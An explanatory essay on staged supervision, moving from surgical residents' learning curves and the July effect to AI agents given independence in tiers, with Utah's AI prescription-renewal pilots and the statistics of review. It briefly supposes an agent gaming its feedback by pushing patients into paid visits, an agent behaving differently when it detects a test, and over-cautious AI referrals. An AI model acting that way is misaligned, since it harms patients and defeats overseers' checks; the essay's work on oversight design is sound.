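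Ten Cate and Taylor (2020), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, consider gallbladder removal a suitable activity. The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile. In the keyhole version of the operation, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long instruments, closes and cuts the duct that drains the gallbladder, and frees the gallbladder from the liver. The main danger is that the surgeon mistakes the nearby common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, for the gallbladder's own duct and cuts it. The patient may then need major repair surgery.

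Ten Cate's scale has five levels. The table applies them to a surgical resident learning this operation.

| Level | What the trainee may do | In a gallbladder operation | Nearest ACGME level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Follows the camera picture and names the ducts when the attending asks | None |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Frees the gallbladder from the liver, and later cuts its duct, with the attending at the table | Direct supervision |
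| 3 | Act with a supervisor close by | Operates while the attending is down the corridor, ready to come in | Indirect supervision |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | Operates without an attending on hand | Oversight |
| 5 | Supervise others | Stands at the table while a newer resident operates | None |

In practice, an attending may let a resident do the easier parts of an operation at level 3 but insist on being in the room when the resident cuts the duct. Supervisors may also trust a resident with a single case or with all cases of a kind. An attending might tell a resident to admit one patient tonight and discuss the case in the morning. Telling the resident to see all such patients alone from now on is closer to issuing a licence, and ten Cate and Taylor want several sources of evidence for that decision. For most small activities, the medical school in Utrecht requires two recent satisfactory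 observations and two recent satisfactory discussions before a student may work without the supervisor in the room.

### Why hospitals entrust one task at a time

Skill at one operation transfers poorly to another. In *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, a review for a US government health agency, Gibbs and Auerbach found that surgeons needed about 15 to 20 keyhole gallbladder operations to become proficient. Most surgeons who then took up a keyhole operation for acid reflux already had basic keyhole skills but still needed 25 to 30 cases. A single certificate for all keyhole surgery would have let them operate unsupervised on reflux patients before they were proficient.

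Competence also depends on the place. A resident trusted with complicated births at a general hospital may need a supervisor again after moving to a referral centre, where nearly every birth is complicated. Competence fades too, so ten Cate and Taylor want each description to include a date on which entrustment expires if the trainee has not practised the task.

Trainees need different amounts of practice, so a fixed number of cases is a poor test of whether a trainee is ready to work alone. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The usual rule let trainees work independently after 140 supervised examinations, but every trainee in the study reached a 90% success rate only after 500. Requiring 500 would keep quick learners under supervision far too long. Ten Cate and Taylor treat such numbers as guidelines for a committee that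 knows the trainee, and report seeing harm where programmes calculated competence from the numbers alone.

Even with a committee, supervisors tend to promote a struggling trainee when the evidence is thin, because they have to justify holding someone back but not letting them through. To counter this, Ten Cate and Taylor propose that every activity's description state what could happen to a patient if the trainee does it badly, so that the committee considers the patient as well as the trainee's career.

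A supervisor has to trust more than a resident's skill. Medical educators list five qualities, with the acronym A RICH: agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. Integrity matters because the attending depends on what the resident reports, as Bosk's surgeons knew. Humility means knowing one's limits and asking for help. A moderately skilled resident who stops and calls the attending when the ducts look wrong can be safer than a gifted one who carries on.

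Before leaving the room, supervisors can test whether a trainee will call for help. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend a structured conversation about whether the trainee knows what to do, understands why, knows the risks, and has a plan for the unusual case. They suggest asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" A good answer shows only what the trainee says in an office, so supervisors also need to have seen the trainee call for help.

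### What a surgeon's first patients risked

When keyhole gallbladder surgery spread through the United States around 1990, most surgeons learned it on courses of one to three days and then operated without structured supervision, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*. Bile duct injuries rose from fewer than 0.2% of open operations to between 0.5% and 1.5% of keyhole ones. Surgeons could no longer feel the ducts, and saw them in a flat picture from an unfamiliar angle.

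Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, measured how the risk of bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder removal changed as surgeons gained experience. They studied 55 surgeons of the Southern Surgeons Club, who had done 8,839 of these operations and injured 15 bile ducts. Experience was the only factor that predicted an injury. Using a model, they estimated the risk at 1.7% in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the fiftieth.

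The study is best known for finding that 90% of the injuries fell within a surgeon's first 30 cases. There were only 15 injuries, and 90% of 15 is 13.5, so the figure is probably an estimate from the study's model and not a count. Gibbs and Auerbach also describe it that way. With so few injuries, the exact shape of the learning curve is uncertain, but it is much more certain that the curve was steep. A Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach cite found injuries in 1.3% of operations by surgeons who had done fewer than 50, and in 0.35% after that. Some of the Belgian injuries happened after a surgeon's hundredth case, so practice did not eliminate the risk.

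These surgeons were fully qualified and operated without supervision. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study that suggests how much supervision might have helped. Eight surgeons did ten supervised operations during their training, and eight others had only two observed sessions. Over the next 21 months, the first group reported major complications in 0.5% of their operations and the second in 2%. The groups were small and the surgeons reported their own complications, but the gap was widest in the first ten operations, as one would expect. Another study in the review found that senior residents learning the procedure had about as many complications as attendings, although the residents had more complex patients.

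Residents now usually do more than 50 of these operations before they finish training, and Gibbs and Auerbach conclude that the learning curve no longer affects patients. That seems too strong, since every resident still has a first patient. A fairer conclusion is that residents now make their early attempts beside someone who can take over.

Much the same happened with surgical robots. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, examined US insurance claims for 637,765 mostly older patients, of whom 15,145 had the gallbladder removed with a robot. They estimated that a surgeon needs 300 to 450 robotic operations to bring bile duct injuries down to the ordinary keyhole rate. The estimate must rest on few surgeons, because 87% of the 4,443 in the study had done fewer than ten. Most of these surgeons therefore exposed patients to the risky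 part of the learning curve and never got near the end of it. Sheetz and colleagues also question the practice of using this familiar operation to build robotic skills, since the patient could have had the safer keyhole version.

### Whether more patients die when new residents arrive

Most medical residents in the US start around 1 July, when the most experienced trainees leave and the others move up a rank. If inexperience leads to more deaths, deaths in teaching hospitals should rise in July. Doctors call such a rise the *July effect*. In Britain, where the change comes in August, it is known as "the killing season".

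Young, Ranji and colleagues (2011), in *July Effect*, reviewed 39 studies and concluded that deaths do rise. Of the 27 studies that measured deaths, six found an increase: five of the 11 stronger studies and one of the 16 weaker ones, which made little or no allowance for how ill the patients were or for the time of year. In the stronger studies that reported the increase as a relative risk, it was between 4.3% and 12%. In a hospital where 27 of every 1,000 patients die, that would mean one to three more deaths per 1,000. These figures come only from studies that found an effect, so the true average is probably lower.

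Other evidence points to little or no effect. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* included 19 studies of the start of the academic year, 14 of which found no difference. Researchers have now published more than a hundred studies of the question, and about four in five report no July effect.

Celdir, Wehby and colleagues (2025) used one of the better recent designs in *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients*. They examined whether outcomes for about 102,000 US admissions for advanced scarring of the liver changed more between May and July in teaching hospitals than in hospitals without trainees. Comparing the changes removes any effect July has on patients everywhere. They found no July effect on deaths, but the odds of death were 1% higher with a margin of error from 12% lower to 16% higher, so their data could not exclude an effect as large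 as the one Young and colleagues reported. *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect*, which covers bleeding from the stomach and upper gut, has the same limitation, with odds 10% higher and a margin from 14% lower to 40% higher.

Celdir and colleagues also found that stays in teaching hospitals became 3% longer relative to the other hospitals, and 19% longer for the sickest patients. They advise caution in interpreting this result, because stays in the teaching hospitals hardly changed while stays in the other hospitals became shorter.

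The July effect on deaths is probably small on average, but it may be real for the hardest cases. One of the stronger studies in the 2011 review found more deaths at changeover after complex heart operations, but not after simple bypass surgery. The average effect could be small even if new residents are less skilled than those they replace, because attendings know when residents are new and probably watch them more closely.

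If closer supervision protects patients in July, the danger may come later in the year. *A Nationwide Study of the “July Effect” Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage* found more heavy bleeding after childbirth in the first half of the academic year than in the second, with the most from October to December. It suggests that residents have more freedom and less supervision by then. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is a plausible reason to be careful about when supervisors step back.

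England tried to make the August changeover safer by having new doctors shadow a working doctor for four days before they start. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* found no significant rise in deaths on changeover day compared with the last Wednesday in July. Death rates were falling over the study period anyway, so it is hard to say how much the shadowing contributed.

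### Failures of supervision, and what simulators save

Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Medical Errors Involving Trainees*, used malpractice claims closed by five US insurers to study why patients do badly, which death rates do little to explain. Reviewers identified 240 cases in which a trainee's error had contributed to a patient's injury. Errors of judgement played a part in 72% of them, breakdowns in teamwork in 70%, and a lack of technical competence in 58%. Most cases had several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

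Supervision was lacking in 54% of the cases involving trainees and 7% of those without. This difference is less informative than it looks, because qualified doctors mostly have no supervisor. Problems in handing a patient over from one doctor to another are a fairer comparison, and they occurred in 20% of cases with trainees and 12% of cases without.

Malpractice claims over-represent serious injuries and patients who sue, so the study cannot show how often residents injure people. The reviewers also knew that the cases had ended badly, which makes an absent supervisor look more negligent. The study does show that when a trainee's error led to a claim, the supervision meant to catch it had failed about half the time. The technical failures arose most often in diagnosing and monitoring patients, and were less often due to poor manual skill than one might expect.

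Simulators can prevent only some of the errors beginners make on patients, but they can reduce errors in manual procedures. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to standard training with or without simulator practice. The simulator group practised until they matched experienced surgeons. Each resident then freed a real patient's gallbladder from the liver, with an attending present. The simulator group were 29% faster and made about one error each on average, while the others made about seven. The errors included burning the wrong tissue. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered any better.

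One study measured actual harm to patients from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into a large vein near the heart. *Use of Simulation-Based Education to Reduce Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections* (Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) describes a Chicago hospital that made residents practise on a model until they passed a strict checklist. Infections in its medical intensive care unit fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 days of central-line use, while the rate in another unit of the same hospital was still about 5. The same group later estimated that the training had prevented about ten infections in a year and saved over $700,000 more than it cost. The 2009 study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, but few other explanations would account for such a large fall in only one unit.

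### Whether future patients can justify the risk

Hospitals usually defend letting residents practise on patients by pointing out that today's attendings will retire, and if residents never operate, there will eventually be no surgeons to replace them. In its requirements, the ACGME names two aims, safe care from residents now and safe care from the same doctors in their later practice.

The numbers are on the hospitals' side. Suppose a surgeon's first 50 patients all ran the 1.7% risk that Moore and Bennett estimated for the very first one, when an experienced surgeon would have exposed them to 0.17%. This exaggerates the danger, and it still comes to

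50 × (0.017 − 0.0017) ≈ 0.8 extra bile duct injuries

over a career in which the surgeon may treat 3,000 people. Hardly anyone who accepts this sort of sum would conclude that surgeons should stop training.

*The Learning Curve* (2002), a New Yorker essay by the surgeon Atul Gawande, describes a harder case. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, adopted a new operation for babies born with the two great arteries of the heart transposed. It raised their life expectancy from 47 years to 63, but even experienced surgeons had to learn it. Of their first 70 patients, 18 died, about a quarter, compared with 6% under the old operation. Of the next 100, five died. At the old rate, about four of the first 70 would have died, so roughly 14 more babies died while the surgeons learned an operation that benefited later patients.

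Le Morvan and Stock (2005), in *Medical Learning Curves and the Kantian Ideal*, argue that adding up the benefits and harms cannot settle whether beginners may practise on patients. Doctors can acquire some skills only on live patients, and beginners do worse than experts, so some patients get worse care than the hospital could have given them so that beginners can learn. Le Morvan and Stock hold that this treats those patients merely as a means, which Kant's principle forbids. They consider several ways to reconcile the principle with medical training and reject them all. They do not call for an end to training, but they conclude that medical practice contradicts the ideal medicine professes.

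When a resident removes a patient's diseased gallbladder, the hospital is not using the patient merely as a means to train the resident, because the operation also treats the patient. But this seems to justify only the operation, not the choice of who performs it. Here too, the strength of the objection depends on the baseline, meaning the care the patient would otherwise have received. If an experienced surgeon was free that morning, the patient took on additional risk for no benefit. If the alternative was six months on a waiting list, the resident may have been the best surgeon the patient could get, and the objection is much weaker.

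Supervision is a better answer because it may mean that the patient doesn't get worse care. If an attending watches the resident operate and stops a wrong cut in time, the patient may face hardly any extra risk. Senior residents and attendings have similar complication rates, which suggests that this can be done. But the answer depends on adequate supervision, which was lacking in half of the trainee claims that Singh and colleagues examined. It also doesn't apply to the babies in London, because their surgeons had nobody more expert to supervise them.

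Simulators reduce the conflict between training beginners and protecting patients. Ziv, Wolpe and colleagues (2003), in *Simulation-Based Medical Education*, call using simulators an ethical imperative, because a hospital that lets residents learn on patients what a simulator could have taught them exposes those patients to risk for no good reason. One can accept this argument without taking a position on Kant's ethics. Some risks remain that no simulator can remove, and these are usually defended by appeal to consent and fairness.

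Patients who know that a beginner will operate, and agree, have made the beginner's education partly their own purpose. ACGME requires residents to tell patients what their role is. But "I'm one of the residents" does not tell a patient that this is the resident's first gallbladder, and a patient who is already on a trolley outside the operating theatre isn't well placed to ask. (What patients need to know before they can agree is a subject for later.)

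The argument from fairness applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Everyone who has ever had a skilled doctor has benefited from the earlier patients on whom that doctor learned, so people who refuse to be practised on leave the burden to others. Gawande's essay presents the hardest case for this argument, because it shows that people with inside knowledge are better able to refuse. When his newborn son had a severe heart defect, a trainee specialist provided much of the boy's hospital care and hoped to continue treating him afterwards. Gawande instead chose one of the most senior cardiologists, whom most parents would not have known to ask for. He concludes that if learning has to harm someone, the harm should fall on everyone alike, and that if not everyone can have the choice to refuse, it may be better to allow it to nobody.

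That conclusion is consistent, but it gives up consent as an answer to Le Morvan and Stock, because patients who may not refuse have not agreed to anything. A hospital that lets patients refuse respects each of them, but its beginners will probably end up treating the people who didn't know they could refuse. Forbidding refusal would spread the risk fairly, but it would force patients to take part.

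A hospital can reduce the conflict but not remove it. It can offer the choice in the same words to every patient, including the doctor's child, and explain the consequences of refusing, such as a later date. Among those who accept, it can assign residents by medical need. ACGME already requires attendings to delegate according to the needs of the patient and the skill of the resident, so the beginner should operate on the straightforward gallbladder and the attending on the inflamed one. The patient with the straightforward gallbladder still runs some extra risk for other people's benefit, but was not chosen on the basis of income or connections.

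## Giving an AI system independence in stages

A resident who has often cut the gallbladder's duct with an attending at the table may do the next operation with the attending down the corridor. *Staged independence* applies this practice to AI. The operator reduces supervision step by step as evidence of competence grows, and restores it when performance drops.

The operator first has to decide what counts as competence. A 2025 proposal in *Academic Medicine* adapts entrustment to AI tools, with three criteria for judging them: ability (doing the task accurately), integrity (being open and honest about how the tool works) and benevolence (keeping to ethical principles). The proposal covers software for educating health professionals, such as tools that screen medical school applications, and reports no test results.

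A clinic could still use these criteria. It can measure the agent's ability by comparing its bookings with a nurse's, and its integrity by comparing its log with what it did. Benevolence is harder to measure. If the agent's feedback is the number of paid video visits it sells, it might book every visit correctly and still push patients into visits they don't need. No single booking would look wrong, so the clinic would have to examine what the feedback rewards.

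### Rules for promotion and demotion

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose rules for moving an agent up and down between tiers of independence. Like ten Cate, they entrust the learner with one skill at a time. The last column applies their tiers to the clinic agent's rescheduling of appointments.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
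| Pre-L0 | Watch | Works as usual | The agent reads how nurses move appointments |
| L0, sandbox | Write drafts that have no effect | Reviews every draft | A nurse marks proposed bookings that no patient sees |
| L1, draft | Prepare outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect | A nurse confirms each new booking |
| L2, autonomous | Act alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in for exceptions | The agent moves appointments itself |

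An agent cannot promote itself. To start drafting, it needs only a person's approval after a period of watching. Later promotions also depend on the *correction rate*, which is

ρ = outputs that a person had to correct / all outputs in the window

where a window is a fixed number of consecutive outputs for one skill. The rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the operator has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must pass that too. A person then has to authorise the promotion. Demotion needs nobody's approval, and happens as soon as the correction rate rises above a second limit or the agent's cases become too unfamiliar.

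Suppose the clinic uses windows of 100 rescheduling requests, about two and a half days' work. It allows promotion at a correction rate of 5% or less and demotes the agent if the rate exceeds 8%. In four successive windows, nurses correct 14, 9, 6 and 4 bookings. The fourth figure is under the limit and lower than the first, so the head nurse may promote the agent to L2. If 11 of a later 100 bookings need correcting, the agent drops back to L1 at once. To return to L2, it must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

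Under these rules, an agent that never needed a correction could never advance, because its rate cannot fall below zero. The windows are also small enough that an agent whose true rate stayed at 4% would still exceed 8% by chance in about one window in 50, so the clinic would demote it for no good reason about twice a year. This is tolerable, since a wrongful demotion takes up some nursing time, while a wrongful promotion may harm patients. A more serious problem is that nurses see only the exceptions at L2, so the number of corrections will fall even if the agent makes as many errors as before. The clinic has to keep checking a random sample, or it will have little evidence for deciding whether to demote the agent.

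Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons an agent's correction rate may rise: the agent has regressed, a professional has changed methods, or the grading criteria have changed. Only regression calls for returning to an earlier version and reviewing the agent's work more often. If the clinic's doctors start wanting longer appointments, the agent needs new examples, and the clinic would learn nothing about its competence by demoting it for keeping to the old length.

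There is very little evidence for the framework. Weber and Taneja, who both work for the company Pheo, tested parts of it on one collection of professional material, using 40 to 60 prompts per comparison and a language model to score the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the system received structured material on how the professional worked. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. They report no confidence intervals, and the answers were scored before any person had checked them. They also never promoted or demoted an agent during the test, so the results provide no evidence that the rules would keep patients safe.

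### Utah's agreements with Doctronic and Legion

Utah has gone further and let companies try staged independence on real patients. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for one company. In October 2025 it signed an agreement to do this with Doctronic, whose AI system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

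A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent illness. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The system is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The roughly 190 medicines it can renew still include some that can do serious harm, such as blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat.

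The agreement reduces supervision in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the system passed on and an annual review of the whole system. In Weber and Taneja's terms, the system works at L1 for the first 250 patients and at L2 from then on. Press accounts describe other arrangements, such as 250 requests for each group of medicines, but the limit in the signed text is 250 patients in total.

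The agreement names things to measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but it does not state what result would allow the next phase. It also has no rule for returning the system to an earlier phase. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but it has not committed in advance to when it would do so.

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry company, fills part of this gap. It covers only the renewal of psychiatric medicines for stable patients, such as common antidepressants, and excludes antipsychotics and controlled drugs. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the system must agree with them on more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the system must agree with them on more than 99%. Monthly reviews of random samples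 follow. The system must also pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

Doctronic's system learns in batches, through new versions, rather than from each case. The agreement allows the company to use clinical outcomes in training and to update the system's guidelines and safety settings. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. Each adjustment changes the system that the physicians had been reviewing (whether an update invalidates the earlier evidence is covered below).

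### What Doctronic's reviewers found

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then looked at the disputed ones. As Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces the state's data sheet, at least one of the two physicians agreed in 97% of cases. Of the cases that the system had passed on, physicians judged 31% over-cautious. For 1,000 requests, those percentages give roughly these numbers:

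| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician thought this right | 193 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician thought this over-cautious | 87 |

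The 97% figure overstates the system's performance. If the second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The 91% figure may understate performance, because physicians also disagree with each other. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. This comparison is sensible, though two physicians can agree and both be wrong.

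They are especially likely to be wrong together if the system has missed something, because they judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no public sign that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. The researchers write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some medicines on the list, such as thyroid hormone, need blood tests to be used safely, and patients may not remember their latest result.

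The results on caution are more encouraging. Over-cautious referrals took up some of those patients' time, but TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state wrote in its data sheet that it was not rushing to reduce them. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that the company had rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements to later phases.

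### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects and other medicines. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, later told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

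The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that the program already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went out. They promised that the system would have to show consistent safety before phase two, and said the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

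This was a good answer about phase one, but it did little to address the objection to phases two and three, in which patients receive medicine that no physician has yet approved. The American College of Physicians raises this point in a letter to the board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. The state's promise about benchmarks is also hard to test because the agreement sets no figure that the system must meet.

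The state has since set up a working group with the board, removed one drug from the list and started an outside evaluation. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch. Nonalgorithmic reports that the system had received 2,317 requests by the end of September and completed fewer than 600 of them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians had safety concerns and disagreed with the system. If the physicians had reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed requests, the rate would be slightly over 2%, too high to pass Legion's first test.

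Doctronic's original twelve-month term ended in late October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to twelve months. The pilot was still running under a state agreement on 1 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), so the state presumably granted the extension.

Utah has also given other systems wider authority. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one from the company Nolla Health that may issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review those for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. The medicines are milder than many on Doctronic's list, which may justify the shorter first phase, but choosing a treatment takes more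 judgment than renewing one.

### What 250 reviewed cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and agree with every one. The true rate of disagreement could still be about 1.2%. A system with that rate would have

(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without a single disagreement. Any higher rate would make a clean record less likely still, so 1.2% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. There is a convenient shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases. For Nolla's first 100 patients, it gives about 3%. The "no adverse events" that Doctronic has announced, over fewer than 600 renewals, would be compatible with a true rate of one in 200, even if the company had heard of every event.

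Legion's system needs more than 98% agreement in 250 requests, which allows up to four disagreements, and more than 99% in 1,000, which allows up to nine. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass, assuming that cases are independent and physicians judge them carefully.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 | Disputed renewals expected in the next 1,000 |
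|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 5 |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 10 |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero | 30 |

A system with a true rate of 3%, 1.5 times what the rule is meant to allow, passes the first test about 13% of the time. It will almost certainly fail the second test, but physicians review those 1,000 cases only after the prescriptions have gone out, so about 30 patients will have received renewals that a physician disputes. To keep such a system from acting alone, the state would have to review more than 250 cases beforehand.

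Rare errors are much harder to find. An error that occurs in one case in 1,000 has about a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 cases, because 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78. Even after all 1,250 reviewed cases, the chance that it has never appeared is 29%. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In phase three, physicians read only 5–10% of renewals, so on average the error will happen 10 to 20 times for each time it lands in the sample.

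The 250 cases also have to cover everything the system may do. Doctronic's list has 191 medicines, so there would be about 1.3 patients per medicine. If each patient asked for one medicine and all were equally common, about 50 medicines would not come up in the first 250 cases. The number missed is probably higher, because popular medicines would take up most of the reviews. A hospital is unlikely to let a resident prescribe a blood thinner alone just because the resident had done well with antacids. Legion's narrower list makes its 250 cases much more informative, and a state that wanted the same for Doctronic could count cases separately for each group of medicines.

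A single clinic handles too few messages to show that an agent makes irreversible errors rarely enough. To have a 95% chance of a year without one, the clinic agent needed an error rate of about one in a million messages. To demonstrate that rate, the clinic would have to review three million messages without finding an irreversible error, which would take 60 years at 50,000 messages a year. A thousand clinics together handle three million messages in about three weeks, but somebody would have to check them all.

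The clinic can learn more by choosing harder cases. If only 500 messages a year conceal an emergency, it makes little sense to spend most of the review on requests to change a date. The clinic could search many clinics' records for 3,000 messages that did conceal emergencies, and add invented ones for symptoms that the records lack. If the agent recognised all of them, its true miss rate would probably be below one in 1,000. The clinic needs one in 10,000, but a nurse who also reads the messages can make up much of the difference.

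Agreement rates also give every disagreement the same weight. A physician who would have preferred a 60-day renewal to a 90-day one lowers the rate as much as a physician who spots a dangerous combination of drugs. An operator should therefore set a separate limit for serious errors, and a single serious error should hold the system in its present phase until somebody has explained it.

### When reviewers stop looking carefully

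All of these calculations depend on reviewers noticing errors. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Psychologists call the second problem *automation complacency*, and it gets worse as the agent makes fewer errors. If the agent gets 999 messages in 1,000 right, a nurse who reads all 200 a day finds one error a week, and after some months may approve messages without really reading them.

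Suppose nurses correct 4% of the agent's bookings. The agent may be making errors in 5% of them, of which the nurses catch 80%. It may also be making errors in 16%, of which they catch 25%. Both give a correction rate of 4%, since

correction rate = error rate × share of errors that the reviewer catches

A promotion rule that relies on corrections will then make promotion more likely when the supervisor pays less attention. As a nurse grows tired of checking, the correction rate falls from one window to the next, just as it would if the agent were improving. The falling rate meets both of Weber and Taneja's numerical conditions, and the same tired nurse may be the person who authorises the promotion.

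One recommended check is for the clinic to plant bookings it knows are wrong among the real ones and count how many the nurse catches. If the nurse finds errors in 4% of the agent's bookings and catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the agent's true error rate is about 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. If the nurse catches only 5 of 20, the true rate is about 16%, and the clinic should improve its reviewing before it gives the agent more independence. Twenty cases give only a rough answer, because catching 16 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The clinic should keep planting cases and combine the results over several months.

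Planted cases only work if they resemble the agent's real errors. A booking for 3 a.m. is easy to catch, and a nurse who catches every one may still miss a booking with the wrong doctor. The clinic must make sure no planted error reaches a patient, and it must keep planted cases out of the agent's feedback, or the agent may learn from mistakes it never made. The clinic should also tell nurses that it plants cases, though not which ones, because they may otherwise reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

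Utah is considering rules on what counts as proper review. A draft law that the state published in November 2026 would require a licensed professional to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five arrangements that would not qualify:

- reviewing only some of the system's decisions
- looking at a decision once the patient has already received it
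- making sure that the software worked or that no field was left blank, without judging the decision itself
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- relying on a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each case

Phases two and three of the renewal pilots would not meet this standard. The draft would not ban them, but a system that acts without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. The rule about overloaded clinicians is probably the most useful of the five, because it applies even in phase one, when physicians nominally approve everything. It cannot ensure that a clinician with plenty of time pays attention, so planted cases would still be necessary.

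### Where the comparison with a resident holds and fails

In slides for the medical board, Utah suggests that it might one day license AI systems much as it licenses physicians, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the physician Eric Bressman also wants AI prescribers to meet standards like those for doctors. The comparison works well for the order of the steps, because a supervisor of a resident or an AI system can entrust one task at a time, start by approving everything, and step back only as evidence accumulates.

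The comparison with medical residents works less well for the evidence behind a promotion. If a hospital wrongly promotes a resident, the harm is limited to that resident's patients, but if a company wrongly promotes an AI system, every copy starts working alone with the same fault. Copies are also worse than residents at checking each other's work, because a second copy will often overlook the same things as the first, while a second resident may notice them.

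An attending who leaves the room relies on the resident's training and conscience, but also on the fact that a resident who hides a mistake may never become a surgeon. An AI system has no career to lose, though the company behind it could lose its reputation and contracts. But the company also earns more when its system needs fewer physicians, so it is in a weaker position than an attending to decide that the system is ready. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians did the first reviews, which gave the state good reason to bring in outsiders.

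AI systems are easier to test than medical residents. A supervisor can ask a resident what they will do when they are unsure, but then has to hope that they will do it late in a night shift. An operator can run the clinic agent through thousands of simulated cases in which it should ask for help and count how often it does. This makes up for some of what the operator can't learn from the agent's character, as long as the agent doesn't behave differently when it can tell that a case is a test.

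Attendings can keep up with a resident, who can only see so many patients in a night, but an AI system could renew 1,000 prescriptions in a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take physicians 50 hours. The system may also become better at the task than the people who review it. If a nurse then corrects bookings that were right, those corrections raise the agent's correction rate and delay its independence. If the agent learns from them, it also gets worse. The clinic then has to judge the agent by what happens to patients, such as how many miss their appointments.

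The main argument for residency, that it is necessary, is also weaker for AI. Hospitals have to let beginners operate because today's surgeons will retire. A software company can freeze a system that works well and run it for years without further experiments on patients. It still needs to update the system when medical guidelines change, but it can prepare those updates from records and simulations. A company that wants its system to keep learning from live cases should therefore have to show that the learning version outperforms the frozen one by enough to justify the extra errors.

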